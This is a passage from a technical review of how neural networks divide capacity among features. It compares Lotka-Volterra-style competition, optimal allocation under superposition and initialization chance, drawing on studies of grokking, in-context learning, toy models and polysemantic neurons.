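It still worked when a fitting method called Lasso set most of the coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were negative, as in competition, and others were positive, as if one circle helped another grow.

A linear system cannot produce the kind of exclusion that distinguishes the ecological theory. In a Lotka-Volterra model, the total harm that species 2 does to species 1 is proportional to the product of their numbers, because each member of species 2 reduces the growth of every member of species 1. In the linear equation, the harm depends on $x_2$ alone. With a coefficient of $-0.02$ and $x_2 = 10$, signal 1 loses 0.2 per unit of time whether its value is 100 or 0.1. At 0.1, this term alone would push the signal below zero, which is impossible for a squared size.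 The linear equation also has no tipping points, since doubling a change in the starting signals exactly doubles its later effect. In a Lotka-Volterra system, a slight lead can determine which species takes over completely.

The linear fit does not rule out such competition. Ding and colleagues fitted only the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps, because after that weight decay dominates and the gradient has little effect on the embedding. A linear system for 29 frequencies has 870 coefficients, enough to fit many curves that a nonlinear process could have generated. But because a linear system fits the data, their experiments contain no direct evidence of Lotka-Volterra dynamics.

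The survivors also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network, it could not do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Two circles could be enough, however, if training started from an embedding that contained only the two frequencies that would become strongest. Networks that started with two random frequencies ended with at least three. Networks that started with one, even the strongest, brought back frequencies whose initial signal had been set to zero and ended with four circles. A Lotka-Volterra population at zero cannot recover like this, but the linear equation allows it through the constant $b_i$, which acts like steady immigration.

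### A race in which the runners do not touch

An early advantage can decide which learned structure wins, even when the structures don't interact. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the frequencies inside single neurons of a network that added numbers modulo 23, a task with 11 frequencies. Each of the network's 512 hidden neurons began with a random mixture of all 11 and ended with essentially one.

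For each frequency in a neuron, let $\alpha$ be its strength in the neuron's input weights and $\beta$ its strength in the output weights. Let $D$ measure how far the two waves are out of step. Early in training, with small initial weights and a squared activation function, He and colleagues show that approximately

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

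while $D$ moves towards zero. Large, well-aligned frequencies grow faster, and growth makes them faster still. If the waves are in step and $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$, the equations reduce to $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$. A frequency that starts 10% ahead of another is then twice as large by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

No frequency appears in another's equation, so none slows the others down. He et al. call this competition, but ecologically it resembles bacteria growing in separate flasks, where the only contest is which flask fills first. When the network trains on 75% of the possible sums and is tested on the rest, weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, but only after the network has memorized its training examples.

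The correlation between initial signal and survival is therefore compatible with both a struggle and a simple race. The experiments on circles suggest some interaction, since a network could do without the other circles if it had two good ones but not if it had two poor ones. The two studies also differ in what survived across the whole network. He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies among the 512 neurons, although each neuron kept only one, while most of the 29 circles disappeared from the shared embedding that Ding and colleagues studied.

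### Competition that follows from gradient training

The frequencies in a neuron do not affect one another because the initial weights are so small that the network's output is close to zero. With initial weights of ordinary size, the output affects training from the start, and each neuron's gradient depends on what the other neurons already contribute. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) analyses that case and finds competition equations in the training dynamics themselves.

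The task is to learn a function that depends on only a few directions in its input:

$$f_*(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma(\mathbf{w}^*_j\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

The input $\mathbf{x}$ consists of $d$ independent random numbers from a bell curve, the $r$ target directions $\mathbf{w}^*_j$ are perpendicular, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$. Zhou and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer and track its mass, the average squared length of its neurons' weight vectors. Training first adjusts the total mass until the network's average output is right. The total then barely changes, so one group of weights can grow only if another shrinks.

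Let $u$ be the mass of a favoured group and $v$ the mass of its competitor. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u\big[-\lambda + A(1-u-Bv) + s(1-u)\big], \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = v\big[-\lambda + A(1-u-Bv)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $A$ and $B$ are positive constants that describe the shared limit on mass, and $s$ is the extra growth that $u$ gains from fitting a part of the target that $v$ cannot fit. This is a generalized Lotka-Volterra system, and its outcome follows from the invasion test. If $v$ is alone and has stopped growing, a small amount of $u$ grows at the rate $s$, so $u$ can always invade. If $u$ is alone, it settles at $1-\lambda/(A+s)$, and a small amount of $v$ then changes at the rate $-s\lambda/(A+s)$, so $v$ can never invade.

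Weight decay keeps the target slightly underfitted, so the favoured group's advantage, $s(1-u)$, stays above zero. In an example that Zhou and colleagues plot, with $A=10$, $B=s=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $u$ settles at 0.991 and $v$ fades by about 0.9% per unit of time. Without weight decay, $u$ approaches 1, the advantage vanishes, and $v$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$.

The same competition occurs twice during training. First, mass moves from irrelevant input directions to the $r$ directions that matter. Most neurons still respond to a mixture of these directions, but a few happen to lie closest to a single target direction and turn towards it while they are still small. Mass then moves from the diffuse neurons to these aligned ones until the diffuse neurons contribute almost nothing, so in this case competition replaces generalist units with specialists.

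Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a network of polynomial size learns the target to within a small error from a polynomial number of examples. They also prove that the network first learns the average output, then the set of relevant directions as a whole, and finally the individual directions. The proof covers a slightly modified version of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In an experiment with 100 input dimensions, 20 target directions and 250 neurons, ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages.

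The theorem requires at least $d^3$ neurons for far fewer than $d$ target directions, so no two directions have to share a neuron or a dimension. The neurons compete for a limited total mass, which makes the size of the weights the scarce resource, as it was with the circles.

### Memorizing circuits against generalizing ones

Competition between whole circuits can explain grokking, in which a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that two kinds of circuit can fit the training examples. A memorizing circuit forms quickly, while a generalizing circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so training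 can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, while a generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for it. Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers that added numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which could only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that only generalized did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and below which training favors memorization.

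This led to a prediction that nobody had reported testing, that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small part of the same data. The network did go back to memorizing, and its test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero once the subset was small enough. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicts. According to the theory, the circuits can coexist near this critical size, and at least six of 200 training runs near it ended with clearly partial generalization.

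A theorem in the same work shows when exclusion is complete. Suppose that several circuits give identical outputs on the training data, so that they are perfect substitutes for one another. Circuit $i$ has strength $w_i$ and needs weights of total size $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, where a smaller $P_i$ means a more efficient circuit. In a plain network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, $\kappa$ is the number of layers. If $\kappa\ge 2$, the best solution gives everything to the most efficient circuit. If $\kappa<2$, every circuit keeps a share,

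$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

In a simulation with $\kappa=1.2$, Varma and colleagues made the memorizing circuit half as efficient as the generalizing one. By this formula, it keeps an eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength. Complete competitors can therefore coexist, contrary to the competitive exclusion principle in ecology. They coexist because the penalty on each circuit rises faster than its strength when $\kappa$ is below 2, so adding a little of a second circuit incurs less penalty than strengthening the first.

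In grokking, the memorizing circuit forms first, but the generalizing circuit replaces it if the dataset is large. If the dataset then shrinks, the memorizing circuit returns, even though the generalizing circuit is well established by then. The final result therefore depends on which circuit is more efficient, not on which formed first. The optimal-allocation view predicts the same result, so grokking supports competition as a description of how training moves between solutions, but not as a rival account of which solution it finally reaches.

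Varma and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their explanation, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing weight decay from a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009, and concludes that weight decay compresses the solution and does not create it. This is weaker evidence against circuit competition than it seems, because once weight decay has driven out the memorizing circuit, removing it would not be expected to bring that circuit back.

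Predictions about timing have had mixed success. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the time to generalization scales with weight decay to the power $-0.64$, so stronger decay brings it sooner, while larger models do not generalize faster. This suggests that timing depends more on the speed of training than on the number of available parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares the model size at which memorizing and generalizing take equally long with the size at which grokking begins. At a weight decay of 0.3, the two sizes ranked all six moduli in the same order. Over all 19 usable comparisons, however, the first size predicted the second no better than the modulus and weight decay alone did. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists circuit competition among several explanations that may operate together.

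### Competitors that share parts

Rival circuits can also use the same components. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer transformers without MLP blocks, trained on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters with their labels, followed by a new example of one of the two. The network can label the new example by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by using the character-label pairings stored in its weights during training.

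In-context learning appeared first, then vanished as a hybrid strategy replaced it. The hybrid uses the stored pairing but works only if the correct label appears somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues measured the balance between the two strategies by swapping the two labels, so that the strategies gave opposite answers. Both were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the hybrid gradually taking over.

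The takeover happened almost entirely in the first layer, where attention heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. The second layer hardly changed, and behaviour stayed nearly the same when Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier versions of the network. This shared layer helped in-context learning, the strategy that eventually lost. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but one given the hybrid's finished second layer learned quickly. Once the hybrid had fully formed, however, in-context learning did not appear even on data that allowed it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

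Their mathematical model has four vectors that gradient descent must learn. In-context learning needs $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, while the hybrid needs $\mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(E_{abc}+\mu\big)\,E_{dbc} + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\rVert^2.$$

$E_{abc}$ and $E_{dbc}$ are the errors of the two strategies. The constant $\mu$ puts in-context learning at a small disadvantage, so only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ stand for the shared second layer, and the last term penalizes having both $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. If $S_a$ and $S_d$ are the squared lengths of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, this penalty makes both $S_a$ and $S_d$ shrink at the rate $4\alpha S_aS_d$, which has the Lotka-Volterra form. Singh and colleagues put this term into the loss by assumption, whereas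 the competition between groups of neurons in the multi-index model follows from training on an ordinary squared error.

The model correctly predicted that in-context learning would persist if it had no disadvantage ($\mu=0$), because it forms faster. Singh and colleagues made matching easier by changing the data so that the new character and its match in the sequence were the same image. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

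Two later studies separate the effects of speed, starting weights and capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random processes. The network could memorize the $K$ processes or learn a general method that works for any process of that type. It memorized them when $K$ was small. Above a first threshold, it learned the general method but later switched to memorization. Above a second threshold, $K_2^*$, it kept the general method. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits and the upper one to a limit on how many processes the network can store. Just below $K_2^*$, the general method lasted for a time roughly proportional to $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$, so halving the distance to the threshold made it last about four times as long.

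In this system, circuits race to form, and capacity determines whether the first to appear persists. A snapshot of a network partway through training could therefore show a circuit that later disappears and miss the one that survives.

Sometimes the starting weights determine which structure survives. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) reduced the training of simplified transformers to a few coordinates and studied cases in which several in-context circuits could solve the same task. The winning circuit depended on the initial values of the coordinates, with sharp boundaries between the regions that led to different circuits. Starting conditions also determine the winner in ecology when neither of two species can invade the other. Here, unlike in grokking, the history of training affects the final result.

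### From surviving solutions to specialized units

The competition view of specialization predicts that strengthening a feature early in training should help it survive, as it did for the circles. It also predicts that tighter limits on the size of the weights should leave fewer redundant features, and that a feature's survival should depend on what else in the network can serve the same function. Rare features should be at a disadvantage because they contribute less to the gradient and so grow more slowly. None of these studies varied how often a feature occurs, but He and colleagues saw a related effect among training examples. Their network first learned the sums that its training data contained in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it memorized those later.

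A structure can survive training without having a unit dedicated to it. A surviving circle, for example, occupies a plane in the embedding that can be spread over all 128 coordinates. Varma and colleagues compare circuits by their outputs and the total size of their weights, which does not show whether any neuron in them is monosemantic. In the character task, the winning strategy seems to consist of generalist units. It has to link 12,800 character classes to their labels with only eight attention heads in the second layer, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store these links in superposition.

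The single-frequency neurons of He and colleagues and the aligned neurons of Zhou and colleagues are exceptions, because the winners in those networks are specialized units. Both networks had far more neurons than features, so every feature could have several neurons to itself. When features outnumber neurons, which features share a neuron depends on how much they interfere with each other when they occur together. The equations for these two networks don't include that interference.

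## The view that capacity goes to the features that lower the loss most

The optimal-allocation view compares the loss that interference adds with the loss that the network avoids by representing a feature.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in networks so small that they could choose every feature themselves. Such a network receives a list of $n$ feature values, compresses it into $D$ numbers and rebuilds it:

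$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. Each feature is present with probability $p$. Its value is a random number between 0 and 1 when it is present and zero otherwise.

In one experiment, networks had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present on every input, the networks used one dimension for each of the five most important features and did not represent the other 15. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, using overlapping directions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important last.

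The pair of features stored on one dimension as $h=f_1-f_2$ shows why rarity has this effect. Suppose the two are equally important. If the network drops one, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, which leaves an expected error of $p/3-p^2/4$. If it stores both, with no bias, the total expected error is $p^2/3$. Storing both gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%. At $p=1\%$, the error is about a hundredth of that from dropping a feature. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%.

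Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of a single feature. When five features each occurred in 5% of inputs, their vectors formed a regular pentagon in a plane. When one feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, its vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

The compressed layer in these networks has no neurons, so a dimension dedicated to one feature is not a dedicated unit. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, the features lined up with neurons. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. At intermediate frequencies, some neurons were highly polysemantic, but those representing the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Of the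 toy results, this comes closest to a rule for which features get their own neuron.

### Capacity and its price

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the trade-off into a problem of dividing a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2}{\sum_j(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2},$$

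where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. For three directions of equal length at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, each overlap is $-1/2$, so each feature has capacity $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$. If the features are independent and vary equally, capacity is also the share of a feature's variance that a reader can recover by projecting the activations back onto its direction.

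The three capacities in the plane add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed $D$, but it can be lower. For example, two directions at 60 degrees in the plane have capacity 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension unused.

As long as extra capacity never raises the loss, the best arrangement uses the whole budget. Giving more to one feature then means taking it from another, so capacity has a price, $\mu$, which is the same for every feature. At the optimum,

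$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le\mu & \text{if } C_i=0,\\ =\mu & \text{if } 0<C_i<1,\\ \ge\mu & \text{if } C_i=1.\end{cases}$$

The left side is the marginal benefit, the amount by which a little more capacity for feature $i$ would lower the loss. Features that share dimensions must all have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving capacity between them would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this shared value even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that value at full capacity. The condition for getting nothing resembles the invasion test, since it depends on whether a feature with almost no capacity could gain any.

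Whether features share capacity depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gains capacity. Suppose two equal features can use one dimension. With diminishing returns, half a dimension might give each feature 70% of the benefit of a whole one, for a total of 140%, so sharing is better. With increasing returns, half a dimension might give each feature only 30%, for a total of 60%, so it is better to give the whole dimension to one feature.

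### A case with an exact solution

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that squares its inputs. The target is $y=\sum_i v_ix_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network has fewer neurons than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$\mathcal{L} = (k-1)\sum_i(n_i-v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2,$$

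where $n_i$ is the squared length of $\mathbf{w}_i$. The first term is the error in each feature's strength, and the second is the interference. The kurtosis $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large.

If every direction has the best length for its capacity, the marginal benefit is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^2.$$

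When $k$ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and features can share. When $k$ is below 3, the denominator shrinks, returns increase, and the $D$ most important features take a dimension each. Setting the marginal benefits equal gives the solution for $k>3$:

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{k-3},$$

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number $\lambda$ is the same for all features and takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$. The price of capacity is $\mu=2\lambda^2$.

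Suppose $k=5$, there are two dimensions, and four features have importances 3, 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The formula becomes $C_i=2v_i/\lambda-1$. If the first feature takes a full dimension and the fourth gets nothing, the middle two must share the other dimension:

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\lambda}-1\Big)+\Big(\frac{1.6}{\lambda}-1\Big)=1, \qquad\text{so}\quad \lambda=1.2.$$

The capacities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The two assumptions hold because the first feature's marginal benefit is 18 even with a full dimension, which is above the cutoff of $2\times1.2^2=2.88$, and the fourth's is only 0.32 with none, which is below it. The total loss is 2.24, compared with 2.72 if the second feature had the second dimension to itself.

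A feature with capacity 1 may not have its own neuron, as with the rotated pair of neurons. Rotating all the directions together leaves this network's output unchanged, so the first feature has its own neuron in only some of the optimal solutions.

### Why rare features can share

If a feature is present with probability $p$ and its values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$. Rarer features therefore have higher kurtosis, and returns diminish once $p$ is below 60%. The same four features divide the two dimensions differently as all of them become rarer:

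| Each feature is present on | Kurtosis | Importance 3 | Importance 1 | Importance 0.8 | Importance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 36% of inputs | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1% of inputs | 180 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

When each feature is active with probability $p$ = 1%, even the least important feature gets some capacity, so two dimensions represent four features. As $p$ falls, interference between two features shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, but the benefit of representing a feature shrinks only in proportion to $p$, so the benefit is larger once $p$ is small enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if few features are active at once, a layer can hold exponentially many, and later layers can still read them with linear maps.

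The comparison with species that share a pond by being active in different seasons fits another result of Elhage and colleagues, whose network readily represented features in opposite directions if they never occurred together. The analogy is limited, because a species that feeds in spring can leave less food for one that feeds in summer, whereas a feature uses up nothing that another feature will need on a later input. Sharing dimensions also depends on the network's nonlinearity. Without the ReLU, the network never gained from representing more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

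The table cannot show how a rare feature fares among common ones, because all the features in this model are equally frequent. Scherlis and colleagues also scale up the values of rare features to keep the variance at 1. In real data, rarer features are usually less important because they contribute to the loss on fewer inputs.

### The exact solution as an ecosystem

For a single dimension, the link to ecology is more than an analogy. All directions then lie on one line, so $(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2=n_in_j$. If the bias stays at its best value, gradient descent in very small steps changes the squared lengths according to

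$$\frac{dn_i}{dt} = 8(k-1)\,n_i\Big(v_i-n_i-\frac{2}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}n_j\Big).$$

Differentiating the loss used by Scherlis and colleagues gives a Lotka-Volterra system, though they did not frame their model this way. In this system, a feature's importance is its carrying capacity, and the competition coefficient between any two features is $2/(k-1)$.

At $k=5$, the coefficient is 0.5. The two features that share a dimension in the example have carrying capacities of 1 and 0.8, and their squared lengths settle at 0.8 and 0.4. The two species with carrying capacities of 100 and 80 settled in the same proportions, at 80 and 40. The fourth feature cannot invade because its carrying capacity of 0.2 is less than $0.5\times(0.8+0.4)=0.6$. When features are present on only 1% of inputs, the coefficient falls to about 0.01 and the features barely compete.

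The equation also shows when the history of training matters. Above $k=3$, the coefficient is less than 1, and the features reach the same final state from any start in which every feature has nonzero length. Below $k=3$, the coefficient is greater than 1, and a head start can determine which feature wins. At $k=2$, an established feature of importance 0.8 keeps out one of importance 1, leaving the loss at 1 instead of 0.64. In this small model, the competition and optimal-allocation views therefore differ only about features that are present on most inputs. With more dimensions, directions can turn away from each other, which changes the coefficients during training, so this result may not hold there.

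### Dividing neurons among subtasks

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the idea of a budget to neurons instead of dimensions. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to output the squares of two independent inputs. A penalty on the size of the weights left many neurons unused, and each neuron in use served only one of the two subtasks.

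When errors on the first subtask counted three times as much as errors on the second, the first had about 2.35 times as many neurons. The ratio stayed roughly constant as Song and colleagues made both subtasks more important relative to the penalty on weights and the network used more neurons. They had already found that the error on a single subtask falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is its number of neurons. An optimal division would therefore keep the ratio constant, since minimizing $a/N_1+b/N_2$ for a fixed total number of neurons gives $N_1/N_2=\sqrt{a/b}$. With $a=3b$, however, the predicted ratio is 1.73, which is lower than the observed 2.35, perhaps because the penalty applied to weights and not to the number of neurons.

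Song and colleagues extended the model to language models. If the number of neurons allocated to each subtask grows in proportion to the network's width, and its depth does too, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width. The loss should then fall as the number of parameters to the power $-1/3$. The measured exponent for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how performance depends on size, was $-0.34$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence.

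The network had 500 times as many neurons as subtasks, so the subtasks did not have to share neurons. The experiment shows that an important subtask gets more neurons, but it does not show which subtasks would get too few if neurons were scarce.

### Do language models leave features out?

The optimal-allocation view allows for both weak superposition, where a network represents about as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest, and strong superposition, where it represents all of them with overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, produced both in toy networks with up to 10,240 features by changing the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features, and the loss was close to the value predicted from the total frequency of the missing ones. When weight decay was replaced with a rule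 that pushed every direction towards length 1, the network represented every feature.

In strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap between many directions in $D$ dimensions is about $1/D$. Frequent features still had an advantage, but it was graded, with no sharp line between dedicated and ignored features. The most frequent features, up to about $D^2/2$ of them, had longer vectors and small overlaps, while the rest had larger overlaps.

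Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which converts activations into a score for each possible next token. Every token's direction had non-zero length, although the vocabulary is many times larger than the width. The squared overlaps between directions fell roughly as 1/width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power $-0.91\pm0.04$. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition.

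The exponent is weak evidence for this, because Song and colleagues also predicted a loss proportional to 1/width from a model in which no neuron is shared. The non-zero lengths are better evidence, but only about the final matrix. If a token's direction there had length zero, its score would be zero in every context, and the model could not lower it when the token is unlikely. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the loss used in language models favours non-zero directions even for unimportant tokens. In a middle layer, by contrast, a model can leave out a rare concept and lose only the information it carried.

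Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that width can decide between the two outcomes. They trained toy networks on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with lengths close to zero. The represented group was always larger than the number of dimensions, and it grew with width until it included every feature. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while the interference from keeping it falls as the network gets wider. The two costs balance at a critical width proportional to

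$$E\,\ln\frac{n}{E},$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones gained representation first and occupied more dimensions, and the rarest came last.

A rough estimate for a language model can treat the latents of the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained as the model's features. With $E=300$ and $n=34$ million, the formula gives a critical width of about 3,500 dimensions, multiplied by an unknown constant of order 1. Large language models typically have a few thousand dimensions or more, so the estimate does not show whether they are wider or narrower than this. Latents are also an imperfect substitute for features. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width, and token frequencies in real text are much more uneven than those in the main experiments of Guo and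 colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that networks do discard features. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. In networks below a critical width, which followed the same formula, the loss stopped falling at a floor that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. It therefore seems most plausible that in a large model most features overlap, common ones have more room, and an unknown number of very rare ones have no representation. None of this work shows that a language model reserves a whole dimension for any feature.

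### Features that occur together

The capacity formula treats every overlap as harmful, which is correct for independent features, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With still less room, a correlated pair merged into a single direction representing what the two had in common. A monosemantic unit for that direction would then represent neither original feature.

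*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar network on real text. Each feature was the presence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct them. For example, "December" added to the evidence for "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in language models.

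The clearest case was the word "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct when it was the only word in the input. But in real passages the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing it. Testing the feature only in isolation would therefore wrongly suggest that the network ignores it.

Predictions based only on importance and frequency have a serious problem because they ignore which features occur together. A rare feature that occurs with common ones can be represented using their directions, while an equally rare feature that occurs in unrelated contexts cannot. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features overlap to save space, from structural interference, where the overlap reflects a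 relationship between the features. Only incidental interference is competition for space in Scherlis and colleagues' sense.

### What the loss leaves open

Even for independent features, the theory predicts the best arrangement, which training may not reach. Some of the clearest toy results come from selected runs. For their small networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and showed the one with the lowest loss, which would be impractical for a large language model. They report that typical solutions were often similar, but that networks with two-dimensional hidden layers were very hard to train with gradient descent.

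Many arrangements of features can also lower the loss equally well. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between feature directions across networks that differed only in their random starting point. When all the inputs were correlated in a common pattern, the angles in different networks matched closely, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.92. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the correlation between the angles was below 0.2. Correlations in the data can therefore largely determine which features end up close together, but without them the arrangement depends almost entirely on the random starting point.

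The same applies to which features a network drops. In the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues, all 10,000 features were equally frequent and equally important, but only some had a direction. Swapping a represented feature for a missing one would not change the expected loss, so the loss cannot explain why a network represented one and not the other.

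## The view that chance at initialization decides which units specialize

When several arrangements of features have the same loss, the random initial weights may determine which one the network learns. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows how these weights can make neurons polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. The paper calls this polysemanticity incidental because the network could reach a low loss without it.

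### How two features end up on one neuron

Their network encodes $n$ features in $m\ge n$ hidden neurons and rebuilds them with the same weights. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages activity in the hidden layer. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, training changes it, up to constant factors, according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}_i}{dt} = \big(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2\big)\mathbf{w}_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,\mathbf{w}_j-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathbf{w}_i).$$

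The first term stretches the direction towards length 1. The second term pushes apart features whose directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and is weak at first if there are many neurons. The third shrinks every weight at the same rate, regardless of its size.

Without the second term, feature $i$'s weight on neuron $k$ grows only if the weight's size is above $\lambda/(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2)$. For example, if $\lambda=0.01$ and $\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2=0.9$, the cutoff is 0.1, so a weight of 0.12 grows and a weight of 0.08 shrinks. As small weights vanish, $\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert$ gets closer to 1 and the cutoff rises, until the feature has a single weight left. The gap between any two surviving weights only widens, so the feature ends up on the neuron where its weight happened to start largest.

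Two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 5 pairs. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, and the features compete until the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, and the neuron keeps both features, representing one with positive values and the other with negative values. The network should therefore end up with roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in this example.

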